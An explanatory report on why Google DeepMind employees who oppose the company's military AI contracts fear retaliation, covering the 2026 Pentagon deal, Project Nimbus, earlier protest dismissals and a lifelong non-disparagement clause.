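# Fear of career retaliation among Google DeepMind staff who object to military AI work

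## The October 2026 reports and the military contracts behind them

Google DeepMind, Google's London-based artificial intelligence laboratory, builds Gemini, the AI models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. In late April 2026 Google agreed to let the United States military use Gemini for classified work, although about 600 employees had signed a letter asking it to refuse. On 21 October 2026 the BBC reported that several DeepMind employees had resigned over the company's military contracts or were about to leave, and that staff were scared to speak out. The Israeli news site Ynet ran the story the next day.

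### What the BBC and Ynet reported

The BBC named two of its sources. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, had resigned that week after three years at the laboratory. Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher, had resigned earlier in October. Two current employees spoke on condition of anonymity. The long extract in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes all four, and only some of the quotes concern fear.

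Liguori spoke most directly about fear, telling the BBC that at Google "people are scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk" and "you feel you are being watched". She also said that her contract forbids her to criticise Google for the rest of her life. Kirsch's quoted remarks are about the oversight of military AI and don't mention fear. One of the unnamed employees asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, which is a small piece of evidence, but their comments were about turnover. They said that people who had joined for the laboratory's original mission might leave, and that recruits at the start of their careers could replace them. The other said that some colleagues were putting up a fight while others thought "it's a big company. What do you expect to change?" That attitude is closer to futility than to fear, because someone who thinks an objection is pointless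 will keep quiet even where objecting is safe.

The BBC also reported, based on conversations with unnamed employees, that staff were scared to speak about AI safety and warfare because their employment contracts prohibit public criticism of the company. The report therefore describes at least two separate fears, one of breaking a contract and the other of a stalled career or lost job. No one quoted mentions a particular person whom Google punished for objecting.

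Google's spokesperson told the BBC that the company follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts. The spokesperson also pointed to "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and to "strict workplace policies" meant to prevent "retaliation of any kind". This response only partly addresses the complaint, because the staff who spoke to the BBC described a fear of speaking publicly, and the channels are for speaking inside the company. Staff may also fear retaliation despite a rule against it if they doubt that managers will follow the rule. Their fear alone does not prove that the rule fails, since employees can misjudge their employer.

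Ynet also reported the fear among staff, in a Hebrew article by וולמן (2026), *גוגל מעמיקה את הקשרים עם הצבא, וחוקרי ה-AI שלה עוזבים במחאה* (roughly, "Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest"). It credited the BBC for the claim, and like the BBC it attributed the fear to the contracts and described worries about human oversight. Ynet wrote that "many" employees were afraid, while the BBC had written only of "staff". Because Ynet's claim rests on the BBC's interviews, it does not independently confirm the BBC's report.

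Other newsrooms did interview Liguori themselves. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) drew on a series of phone and text conversations with her. The Intercept, an American outlet, published it on the same day as the BBC's report. In Britain, openDemocracy published its own interview, *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026), on 6 November, and Tech Policy Press carried Breese's reporting the same day. These reports document Liguori's reasons well, but they add no second named witness to the fear.

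In May 2026 a DeepMind researcher criticised the Pentagon agreement to Fortune but asked for anonymity to speak freely about their employer, so this caution predates the BBC's reporting by months. However, IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* recounts that Liguori had complained to Bloomberg under her own name while still on the staff. She said then that management had responded to employees' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership.

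### What the staff objected to

Liguori objected on moral grounds, telling Biddle that she could no longer work for a company that was going to help kill people. In her resignation letter to colleagues, she urged them to "stay human" in the face of military work and wrote that racing to deploy AI agents in the present state of the world would "definitely be a net evil". Kirsch objected to Google's lack of control over its AI. He told the BBC that the company "seems to have no right to control or veto" the Pentagon's uses of it and has limited knowledge of how the military deploys it. He judged Google's governance too weak for classified settings and for safely building superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) later on. His objection might soften if Google could see misuse and stop it, but Liguori's would remain even if every safeguard worked.

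The 600 or so employees who wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in April combined the two. They named lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance as the harms they feared most. They argued for refusing all classified work, rather than only the worst of it, because on a secret network such uses could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The researcher who spoke to Fortune also complained that Google had never clearly told staff it was negotiating the agreement or had signed it.

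### The terms of the classified deal

According to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Google signed the classified deal at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, the same day that the employees sent their letter. The deal amended an existing Pentagon contract and gives the military access through an API, which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. The Next Web noted that Gemini was already available to three million Pentagon personnel on unclassified systems. The amendment extended the military's access to classified work, which Google could expect to know less about.

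The agreement's central term lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). The agreement also gives Google no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", so the law sets the limit on what the Pentagon may do with Gemini. American law allows more surveillance than many people assume. According to legal experts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), several statutes and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution appear to rule out mass surveillance of Americans, but the authorities may lawfully buy commercially available data from brokers and have an AI system piece it together, which can amount to mass surveillance in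 practice.

The deal has a passage on mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets. It says the system "is not intended", and "should not be used", for either purpose without "appropriate human oversight and control". Experts told Nolan that these words place no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. "Should not" expresses an expectation, and a drafter who wanted to impose a duty would normally write "shall not". The wording also leaves room for autonomous weapons wherever human oversight is "appropriate", and a company without a veto is badly placed to insist on its own judgment of when that is so.

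Tom's Hardware reported that Google also agreed to help change the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. These make the model refuse certain requests or block certain outputs, and they would otherwise have been the only restraint that worked without anyone at Google watching. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, read the term strictly, as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful that it wants to do.

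Bullock thought OpenAI's comparable agreement was somewhat tighter because, unlike Google's, it seemed to contain a contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, called Google's terms "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Both judgements are tentative because, as Bullock cautioned, OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract, and other clauses might undo the assurances in it.

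Google's public position is firmer than its contract. Its spokesperson said in April that the company still held to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes this as a red line that Google and OpenAI both claim to hold, and reports critics' objection that the contract language behind it is not legally binding. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. It could refuse that work because it was a separate project. Under the classified deal, Google supplies a general tool, and individual uses do not require its approval.

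The researcher who spoke to Fortune, though a critic of the deal, said in May that models like Gemini were too large and slow to run on something like a drone. The researcher was worried about precedent, arguing that once companies have supplied general-purpose AI on these terms, they will find it hard to tighten those terms for later, more capable systems.

On 1 May 2026 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight companies: Google, SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" on two tiers of classified network, and as a step towards making the American military "an AI-first fighting force". Some accounts give seven companies because the morning's press release listed seven, and the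 Pentagon added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was notably absent. It had refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", a designation previously used only for foreign firms, and Anthropic went to court. Google's managers could thus tell staff that competitors had accepted similar terms and that refusing carried legal and commercial risks. Both points were true, but neither addresses the complaints of Liguori and Kirsch, which would apply equally to the other seven companies.

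### From the 2014 promise to the 2025 Principles

Many DeepMind staff felt that the deal broke a long-standing commitment. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders obtained a promise that their technology would not be used for military purposes. A decade later, TIME still described DeepMind as a division that "has pledged to never work on military technology", in a report on a letter from nearly 200 DeepMind workers asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations. The conflict arose because Google's Cloud business sells computing services, including AI that DeepMind developed, to governments and armed forces. Google could therefore sell a DeepMind engineer's work to an army even if the engineer had never worked on a military project.

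Google adopted its AI Principles in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against Maven and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot, and Google chose not to renew the contract. In the principles, Google pledged not to design or deploy AI for weapons, or for other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

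The 2018 document did not ban military work, though people sometimes remember it that way. In it, Google said it would keep working with governments and the military "in many other areas", such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The prohibition also depended on a technology's "principal purpose", which is injury for a targeting system but arguably not for a general-purpose model that writes code, translates cables and can also help to choose targets. Google might have signed something like the classified deal under the old rules, but it would have had to defend the decision to staff who could cite a written prohibition.

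In February 2025 Google removed its list of applications that it would not pursue. *Responsible AI*, a Google post that Hassabis co-authored, replaced the old structure with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The company kept a commitment to weigh whether benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", and a promise to remain consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google's current Principles also call for "appropriate human oversight", nearly the same wording as in the Pentagon contract. Managers judge how such rules apply in each case, so employees can hold Google to them much less easily than to a list of forbidden uses.

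Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who campaigned against the classified deal and then quit, objected in Transformer that Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Judging by the texts, Turner is right about the part that mattered to the staff. Hassabis's statement is defensible only if "principles" means the weighing of benefits against risks, which survived, and excludes the specific bans.

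### Project Nimbus

The other contract Liguori cited is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement that Google and Amazon signed in 2021 to build data centres in Israel and supply cloud computing to the country's public bodies. Ynet wrongly dates the signing to 2024, which makes Nimbus look like part of the recent turn towards military work. The contract was about two years old when Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through the grid.

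Google has repeatedly said that Nimbus is "not directed at" highly sensitive or secret military work related to weapons or intelligence. Biddle says the contract provides advanced AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers. These descriptions can both be true, because an army also runs payrolls and warehouses, and "not directed at" describes Google's intentions. Those intentions don't easily settle the disagreement, because the contract limits Google's ability to act on them. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that neither company may shut down its services in Israel or deny them to particular government entities. Google would therefore break the agreement if it withdrew the service because it disliked how the Israeli military was using it. Google also gave up much of its power to refuse later uses in the classified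 deal, which concerns a different government and different products.

### Why Google does this work

In a memo to staff after the classified deal, Google said that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. Its spokesperson said the company helps government agencies with logistics, cybersecurity, diplomatic translation, vehicle fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also said that selling access to commercial models on industry-standard terms "represents a responsible approach to supporting national security".

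The 2025 post had already set out the larger argument that democracies should lead the global competition in AI, and that companies sharing democratic values should work with governments on AI that "supports national security". According to TechSpot's account of reporting in Business Insider, Hassabis made a similar case at a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026. He said that he was comfortable with Google's position and thought it reasonable to help democratically elected governments in fields including cybersecurity and biosecurity. At the same meeting, Tom Lue, a vice-president for global affairs, said the company was "leaning more" into national security work.

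There is a serious case that the missing veto is proper deference. Unlike a technology company, an elected government answers to voters and courts, and the Pentagon holds that private firms should not have the final say over how it uses their products. But the contract permits far more than examples such as biosecurity and fleet maintenance. Few of the objectors would have resigned over those uses, and a contract limited to them would have been easy to write. Google instead signed one for any lawful purpose, with a government that had just punished a competitor for seeking limits on use.

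### London staff, Californian parent

DeepMind stayed in London after the 2014 sale. Hassabis believes the world needs more than one centre of thinking about AI, according to Fortune (2026). But DeepMind's staff have long worked in several countries. By 2022 it had more than 1,000 employees and a presence in at least five cities outside London, including Paris, Montreal and Mountain View, California (Fortune, 2022). In 2023 Google merged its California-based research group, Google Brain, into DeepMind.

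Authority over DeepMind has also moved closer to its parent company. In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running the laboratory day to day and became its chair, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a message to staff from him and Pichai. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, reports to Pichai.

The legal protection available to an employee who criticises a military contract generally depends on the country where they work. British law on whistleblowing and dismissal applies to an engineer in London, while California and federal law apply to a colleague in Mountain View, who may be training the same model. They can therefore have different rights if Google disciplines them for making the same statement about the Pentagon deal.

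## What retaliation is, and what is known of it at Google

Retaliation, in the everyday sense, is harm that an employer does to a worker because of something the worker said or reported. The employer must therefore know who spoke. The harm can be milder than dismissal, such as a demotion, a blocked promotion or a move to a worse project. The law protects only some kinds of speech, so a worker can suffer retaliation in this sense and have no legal remedy.

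The managers' reason for acting is usually the hardest part of retaliation to establish. The worker has to infer it from the timing, from whatever the managers wrote down, and from how the company treated people who behaved the same way over a different cause.

### What people confuse with retaliation

A chilling effect is silence caused by the expectation of punishment. A company that never retaliates can still have a severe chilling effect if its staff expect it to. A company could also punish a few people so discreetly that nobody else hears of it, in which case the punishment would not deter others.

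Discipline for breaking a conduct rule is harder to separate from retaliation. If an employee blocks a corridor to protest against a contract, the company will say that it punished the obstruction, not the opinion. A useful test is whether it would have punished someone who blocked the corridor for a cause that its managers liked. If it would not, the rule is a pretext. This test only works for rules about behaviour. A company could pass it by applying a rule against criticising its contracts to everyone, but it would still be punishing speech.

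Managers who ignore an objection do not harm the objector in the sense that retaliation requires, even if being ignored is demoralising. Lost prospects at other employers are a real harm, but those employers inflict it, so it is retaliation only if the original employer helped cause it, for instance by giving a vindictive reference.

### Sorting the October claims

Most of what staff told the BBC describes a chilling effect, because they said they feared retaliation, not that they had suffered it. Liguori's remark about feeling watched is relevant to whether the employer knows who spoke. Staff who believe that managers read their messages will be careful even in private conversations. Singling out critics for monitoring could be a punishment, although monitoring alone is not.

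Staff who fear the employment contract are afraid of being disciplined or sued for breaking a written rule. Liguori worried more about being sued. She told Breese she had always been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different". The colleagues who thought objecting was futile expected managers to ignore them. וולמן wrote in Ynet of harm to careers, which could mean a stalled promotion at Google or difficulty getting hired at another laboratory. These two fears require different evidence.

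Liguori also described things that had happened to her. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she asked to discuss Project Nimbus in a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She then began sharing news articles about the contract in internal channels. According to Breese, posts containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking internal policies against "aggressive language". The refusal is a case of being ignored. The deletions enforced a conduct rule and restricted what she could say, but they didn't affect her job or pay. They would look worse if Google allowed the same word in posts about other wars, but her account doesn't establish whether it did.

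None of the October claims therefore has all four parts. Earlier cases are needed to judge whether the staff had grounds for their fear.

### The walkout organisers and the ethics team

In November 2018 thousands of Google employees walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. The following spring two of the organisers, Claire Stapleton and Meredith Whittaker, told colleagues that managers had retaliated against them. Stapleton, who worked in marketing at YouTube, said managers told her they were demoting her but backed down after she hired a lawyer. Whittaker said Google told her to give up her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay. Google denied retaliating against either of them. Both left in 2019, and no court ruled on their accounts.

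The dispute was over why the two organisers' roles had changed. Nobody disputed that they had spoken out or that Google knew. Large companies reorganise often, so a change of role a few months after a protest may be a coincidence. Two organisers reported similar treatment, which makes coincidence somewhat less likely, but this is far from conclusive because the walkout had several organisers and thousands of participants.

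The dispute over Timnit Gebru's departure in December 2020 concerned a different part of the definition. Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics research group with Margaret Mitchell, had co-written a paper on the risks of large language models. Managers wanted her to withdraw it or remove Google employees' names. She set conditions for complying and said that if they were not met, she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she said that it had fired her.

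If she resigned, Google did her no harm and there was no retaliation. But she had offered to negotiate a leaving date, which is not resigning on the spot, and Google cited her email as a reason for ending her employment at once. On that account, Google dismissed her partly because of something she wrote. Its best defence is that it objected to her ultimatum and her conduct as a manager, rather than to her views about language models.

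Two months later Google fired Mitchell, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. Her supporters saw the firing as a second reprisal. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) covers the resignation that April of Samy Bengio, the manager who had overseen the group. It describes both women's departures as an "ouster", which leaves open who was right about Gebru's departure. No court ruled on either case. The episode is still relevant to DeepMind because Gebru and Mitchell worked on AI in Google's research division, and Google later merged the AI part of that division into DeepMind.

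### Ariel Koren and the sit-ins over Project Nimbus

The first disputed case over Project Nimbus came soon after Google signed the contract. Ariel Koren, a marketing manager in Google's education business, had led a campaign to drop it. According to Fortune (2022), she said Google told her soon after she voiced her concerns that her role was moving to São Paulo and she had 17 days to relocate or lose her job. In the end she did not have to move, because staff in São Paulo could work remotely.

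The sequence looks suspicious, and 17 days is very little notice for a move to another continent. But Google said it investigated and found no retaliation. The National Labor Relations Board, the American agency that polices how employers treat collective action by workers, also investigated and dismissed the case. The dismissal is the best evidence on Google's side in any of these disputes, because it came from an outside body that looked at the facts. The board decides only whether there is a case under American labour law, so the dismissal doesn't establish that Koren was wrong about her managers' motives.

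Fear of retaliation over the contract was already common by then. In October 2021, more than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers signed a letter against Nimbus, all withholding their names "because we fear retaliation", according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI engineer claims dismissal for opposing tech sales to Israel*.

The largest set of dismissals followed in April 2024, when employees held a ten-hour sit-in at Google's offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Google fired 28 people who had taken part and then about 20 more, according to Mezha (2024). *Google fired a software engineer over an anti-war demonstration* (Del Valle, 2024) reported that more than 50 employees had complained to the labour board of unlawful retaliation and asked for their jobs back. The two counts differ slightly, so "about 50" is the safest total. A complaint to the board is an allegation and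 does not by itself prove retaliation.

Conduct is a serious explanation for most of the dismissals. Those employees occupied offices for a working day, and many employers would dismiss people for that whatever the cause. The protesters can answer that Google could have warned or suspended them instead, and that it punished them so severely because of what the protest was about. Testing that answer would require a comparable occupation over another issue, and there isn't an obvious one. The 2018 walkout was far bigger, but its participants left the buildings instead of occupying them.

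One engineer's account doesn't fit the explanation that staff were fired for their conduct. He told reporters that he had only talked to the protesters, come back at about five o'clock to ask how it was going, and finished the day on a nearby couch. He worked normally the next day, and Google dismissed him by email that evening. He told Mezha's source that nobody from human resources had asked him whether he took part. Google maintained that the people it fired in this second group had participated.

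If his account is accurate, he did not break any rule against occupying an office. That would not by itself make his dismissal retaliation, because Google may have sincerely believed he took part and fired him for that. The distinction hardly matters to his colleagues, since following the rules no longer guarantees that they will keep their jobs. A company that mistakenly dismisses bystanders will therefore deter more people than one that dismisses only protesters.

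Some of the dismissed workers had misjudged how much criticism Google would accept. One told Fortune (2024) that he had watched executives, including Pichai, speak emotionally at work about the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and had "followed their lead". This is weak evidence of a double standard, because a sit-in is a different act from an executive's statement. But it suggests that employees judge the risk of speaking partly by what their leaders do, which can be a poor guide to how the company will treat a protest.

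### The dismissed DeepMind engineer

Google has dismissed at least one DeepMind employee after protests against military work. The engineer has not been publicly named, and the case is now before a British employment tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Foxglove, the campaign group supporting the claim, gave its account in *Google facing court for retaliation against Gaza whistleblower* (May 2026).

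On that account, the engineer questioned Google's work for the Israeli military in internal forums, emails and flyers. After Google rewrote its AI Principles in February 2025, the engineer helped organise a petition asking it to restore the ban on weapons and surveillance, and several hundred colleagues signed. Human resources staff then called the engineer to meetings. The engineer later distributed more flyers and posters, and Google ended the engineer's employment. Foxglove dates the dismissal to October 2025, and Computer Weekly dates it to September.

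The engineer handed out flyers in DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of providing "military AI" to forces "committing genocide". In the flyers, the engineer also asked colleagues, "Is your paycheck worth this?", according to NDTV.

The engineer's claim is for unfair dismissal, discrimination against the belief that no one should be complicit in war crimes, and punishment for whistleblowing. A DeepMind spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the account "does not accurately reflect the facts" and that the company would not dismiss anyone for sharing opinions or debating constructively in line with its policies. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

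The speech, Google's knowledge of it and the harm all seem clear enough, but the reason for the harm does not. The engineer's meetings with human resources could help either side. Foxglove says that they left the engineer with "the strong impression" that Google discouraged any communication criticising the new AI Principles or linking Google's British company to the war in Gaza. If the staff at those meetings objected to the content of the speech, the engineer is close to proving retaliation. But an impression is weaker evidence than an explicit instruction, and Google could reply that it had warned the engineer about the manner of the protest and that the engineer carried on regardless. Its phrase "in line with our company policies" points towards that defence. Notes of the meetings would probably reveal more about the reason than either side's public statements.

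This case also suggests that the fear in the October reports rested on more than rumour. The BBC's sources named no punished colleague, but Google had dismissed an engineer from its London office about a year earlier, after a protest on the same subject, and the claim had been public for five months.

### Critics who kept their jobs

Several people criticised Google's military work openly and report no punishment. Alex Turner, who campaigned against the classified deal, wrote to the chief executives of Google, DeepMind and Google Cloud in February 2026 about the company's contracts with American immigration agencies. None replied. He also posted criticism in a discussion channel open to all of DeepMind, where one message drew more than 125 approving reactions. In April he messaged Hassabis. He thought the worst realistic outcome was being asked to go through his manager next time (Turner,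 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*).

He was often ignored, but he describes no demotion, warning or threat. He left by choice after Google signed the deal. His prospects elsewhere don't seem to have suffered, since he says he declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Yet although he was a confident critic, he writes that he was scared at times, and he adjusted his behaviour to what he thought Google would tolerate. He understood that the company disapproved of organising through large internal channels, so he noted who had reacted to his posts and approached them privately.

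Andreas Kirsch went further by criticising the company in public while employed there. He called himself "ashamed" of the Pentagon agreement, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’*, and published a critical essay on the laboratory's governance. He remained on the staff until October, and his published comments to the BBC mention no consequences for himself. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, had less to lose because he was resigning when he accused management of deciding such things without debate. Google let him serve out his notice until the end of August.

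Liguori also belongs on this list. She campaigned against Nimbus inside the laboratory for more than a year and complained to Bloomberg under her own name, and she left by resigning. IBTimes UK reported that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents openly signed the April 2026 letter to Pichai.

These cases are good evidence that Google does not punish every critic, but weaker evidence that an ordinary critic is safe. A director or a well-known researcher is expensive to replace and can find other work quickly. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, publicly signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon in March. When he decided to leave for a start-up that summer, Pichai held several meetings to try to keep him, according to Turner. Dean's case is weak evidence of how Google would treat a junior engineer.

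The people Google dismissed had mostly used sit-ins, flyers and posters, while those who kept their jobs had mostly used letters, emails and discussion channels. This fits Google's claim that it punishes conduct and tolerates opinions. But the dismissed workers were also protesting mostly about Israel, while Turner and Kirsch were mainly concerned with the American government, so Google may instead tolerate one kind of criticism more than another. Liguori's case is some evidence against this second explanation, because she criticised the Israeli contract at length and Google deleted posts instead of dismissing her. There are too few cases to rule out either explanation.

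Management may also have become more cautious. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), managers in London have been "timid" about opposing a union that staff are about to vote on. The two employees who spoke to Steinhorn in favour of the union still did so anonymously. Fear is one explanation, but anonymity was also partly a tactic, as they took inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no public leaders.

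### Whom to count when estimating the risk

Someone deciding whether to protest might estimate the risk of dismissal from past cases, but the result depends almost entirely on whom they count. Google dismissed about 50 people after the 2024 sit-ins, when its parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 180,000 employees. Counting all of those employees gives a risk of about 1 in 3,600, or 0.03%, which seems negligible.

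But nearly all of those 180,000 people took no part in a sit-in, so they ran no risk of dismissal for joining one. If, hypothetically, 100 people had taken part or lingered nearby, the same 50 dismissals would mean a risk of one in two for each of them. With 200 people, the risk would be one in four. Either figure is hundreds of times higher than the risk calculated across all 180,000.

Would-be protesters can best estimate their risk of dismissal from what happened to people who took the same action and whom Google could identify. For a sit-in, those are the participants in earlier sit-ins, and for a letter, they are earlier signatories, who have fared much better. About 600 employees signed the April 2026 letter, and there are no reports that Google dismissed any of them for it. If each signatory had independently faced a 1 in 200 chance of dismissal, the probability that none would be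 dismissed is only about 5%, so the true risk seems to be lower than 1 in 200.

This calculation is too reassuring because it treats the signatories' risks as independent. Google would have decided how to respond to the letter as a whole, so its restraint is closer to one observation than to 600. A different chief executive or a more embarrassing letter could lead to a different decision. The calculation should also exclude any signatories who withheld their names, since Google could not punish people it could not identify.

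Counting only protesters can also mislead, because they are not a random sample of staff. People who expect punishment tend to stay silent, so those who speak are disproportionately senior, financially secure or ready to leave. An engineer with a mortgage, or a visa that depends on the job, may face a higher risk than those protesters did and would suffer more from losing the job. Ideally the engineer would find the share of people who lost their jobs after protesting in the same way, at a similar rank and in the same office, then subtract the share of comparable colleagues who lost theirs for unrelated reasons. DeepMind's London office has one known dismissal and an unknown number of people who handed out flyers, so the engineer can't calculate a percentage.

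Dismissals are also the easiest harm to count. A manager who passes over a critic for promotion leaves no public record, and the critic may never learn why. The number of reported dismissals therefore leaves out other forms of retaliation, and it may include some dismissals that were not retaliation.

### Proving retaliation and having reason to fear it

To prove retaliation, someone has to show all four parts, including the employer's reason. In the disputes described here, no court or agency is known to have found that anyone did. The labour board dismissed Koren's case, the tribunal has yet to rule on the DeepMind engineer's, and the older disputes never reached a judgment. It would therefore be wrong to state as fact that Google retaliates against critics of its military contracts.

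Reasonable fear requires much less, because an employee has to decide what to do without seeing the company's files and needs only a realistic chance of serious harm. Even if Google was entitled to make every one of these dismissals, an employee could sensibly conclude that they may lose their job over a protest that goes beyond what Google allows, and that they might not know what it allows until they have gone too far. An engineer in London who is considering handing out flyers has good grounds for that fear, because a colleague lost a job after doing the same thing. The grounds are much weaker for someone considering signing a letter that hundreds of others have signed.

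## The contract clause that forbids criticism for life

Some British employees of DeepMind have contracts with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids them to criticise Google in public, both while they work there and after they leave. The Washington Post reported this on 3 November 2026. It had seen one such contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). The clause lasts for life because the contract set no end date, according to Spider's Web's Polish article *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) (roughly, "Google is developing powerful AI. Employees demand the right to warn").

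Google's response supports the report, which would have weak evidence if it relied only on one contract and two anonymous employees. The company told the Post that contracts for new staff no longer include the part that applies after employment, so earlier contracts must have contained it. Liguori had described the same restriction to the BBC two weeks earlier.

Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) points out that nobody has disclosed how many people the clause binds. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about it, but some may have joined out of sympathy, and others who are bound may have kept quiet. Nor is it known when Google began using the clause, though it was probably in use by May 2023, when Liguori joined. Breese describes it as an agreement that Google employees sign, which is broader than the evidence, because the Post's report concerns DeepMind staff in Britain.

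Accounts of the report paraphrase the clause, so its exact scope is unclear. An essay arguing that every AI company should refuse military work might count as criticism of Google, and a cautious person would probably assume that it did.

### Criticism and secrets

The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* calls the clause forbidding criticism a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), but an NDA restricts sharing confidential information.

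Google published its 2025 AI Principles, which no longer ban weapons, so a confidentiality clause can't stop a former engineer from mentioning the change. But a non-disparagement clause forbids her from writing in a newspaper that Google broke its word by dropping the ban, because that criticises the company. An engineer who tells a friend that an unreleased Gemini model is superb has revealed a secret without disparaging anyone.

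Someone who signed the clause may be liable even if their criticism is true. Truth is a defence to libel in England, but a claim for breach of contract depends on what the person promised, and an accurate statement can still break a promise not to criticise.

A confidentiality clause already protects Google's secrets, so Google doesn't need the non-disparagement clause for that. Deleting the non-disparagement clause would give staff less freedom than some of the coverage implies. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) recounts that one employee told the Post that the public "deserves to know" about AI's harms, and that people often learn of them only when staff speak out. Without the non-disparagement clause, that employee could eventually publish an essay arguing that Google's military contracts are dangerous. They still could not publish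 the results of a secret safety test, unless doing so was a protected disclosure, which neither kind of clause can lawfully block.

### From Liguori's interview to Google's assurance

Liguori knowingly broke the clause when she spoke to the BBC in October. On the day the interview appeared, Kirsch congratulated her on X and highlighted the BBC's statement that contracts were making staff afraid to speak. He called it "very important", according to Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026).

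Her former colleagues then read their own contracts, and many found the same restriction, according to a Brazilian account, Jornal 24 Horas' *Funcionários do Google querem 'revelar a verdade sobre a IA'* (2026). In the discussion that followed on the company's own platform, where managers could presumably see it, some employees criticised the clause and others posted emojis alluding to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Those employees, at least, were willing to criticise Google in front of colleagues, though the clause kept them from doing so in public.

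A Google executive told the company's British staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who criticised it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post about the change to new contracts and said "we've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Google left existing contracts as they were, and staff are asking it to change those too.

Breese credits Liguori with forcing Google to reverse its position. Her interview plausibly prompted the executive's assurance, which came within about two weeks of it and after dozens of colleagues had complained. It is less certain that she prompted the new contracts, because Google had changed them "recently", in Radar Digital's paraphrase, and may have done so before she spoke. Google also says it was already its practice not to enforce the clause, and there are no reports of it suing a former DeepMind employee for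 criticism.

Ette Media published an interview with Liguori on 9 November in which she encouraged others to speak despite their contracts. The interview contained no further concession from Google, and no outlet had reported a change to the old contracts by early December.

### Why an unenforceable clause can still deter

It is doubtful whether Google could enforce the clause in court. One employee told the Post that if it couldn't, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". This inference about motive is weak, because employers often reuse standard terms without much thought, and Google may have wanted a remedy against some extreme future case. But the clause can intimidate people whatever Google intended.

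An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a former DeepMind researcher wants to publish an article criticising the classified deal. She thinks there is a 1% chance that Google will sue her, and that if it does, she has an 80% chance of winning. Winning would still cost her £100,000, because the winner of an English lawsuit usually recovers only part of their legal costs. Losing would cost her £600,000 in damages and both sides' fees. Her average loss if Google sued would be:

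0.8 × £100,000 + 0.2 × £600,000 = £200,000

Multiplying this by the 1% chance of a lawsuit gives an expected cost of £2,000.

Suppose also that the article would be worth £1 to each of 100,000 people. Its total benefit would be £100,000, fifty times her expected cost of £2,000. But she receives only £1 of that benefit. If the satisfaction of having spoken is worth another £500 to her, she stays silent because the £501 she would gain by publishing is less than her expected cost.

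She would stay silent even if she were certain to win, because her expected cost would be 1% of £100,000, or £1,000, still about twice what she gains. A clause that any court would throw out can therefore deter her if she has to pay to get it thrown out. At her original odds of winning, she would publish only if she thought the chance of a lawsuit was below about 1 in 400.

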